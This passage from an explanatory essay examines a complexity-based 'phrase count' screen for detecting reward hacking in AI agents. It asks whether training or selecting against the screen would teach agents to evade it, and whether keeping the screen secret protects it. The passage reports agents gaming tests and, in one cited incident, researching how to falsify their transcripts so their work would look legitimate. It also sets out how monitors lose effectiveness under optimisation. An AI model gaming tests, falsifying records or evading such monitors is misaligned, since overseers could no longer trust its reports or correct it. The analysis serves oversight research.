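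The experiment shows that training can lower complexity substantially without making the system worse at its task. It used movements and compressed length, so it doesn't show how easily a language model's tool calls would change. If a company penalised agents for setting off a complexity alarm during training, the agents could learn to avoid the alarm and still game the tests. Other checks carry the same risk. Desai and colleagues cite earlier work in which inspecting an agent's reasoning caught hacks that other checks had missed, but became less effective once training optimised against it.

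A company could reply that it would keep the screen secret and never use it in training. The agent would then get no reward for a normal phrase count and would have no particular reason to aim for one. This is a good reply to the concern about deliberate evasion, because padding a trace takes extra steps and none of the cases described here involved an agent trying to adjust its complexity.

Keeping the screen out of training is difficult, however. If the company removes flagged runs from its training data, the next model learns only from runs that passed. If it compares several versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms, it is selecting for a normal score even though no version was trained on it. Training for other goals can also change the score. An agent that learns to use fewer steps or avoid repeating itself will have a different phrase count whether or not it is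 gaming.

Secrecy also doesn't stop agents from guessing how they will be checked. The agents in the Hugging Face incident believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached the answer. According to METR, OpenAI had apparently not implemented such a check, yet the agents did extensive research into falsifying their records. They were trying to make their work look legitimate to a reader. That wouldn't necessarily bring a phrase count back to normal, but a falsified record could change the count by accident.

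The larger problem is that secrecy would protect any detector in the same way. A company could also keep an encoder or a set of rules out of training, and both have caught reward hacking in tests. No one has yet measured a detection rate for a phrase count.
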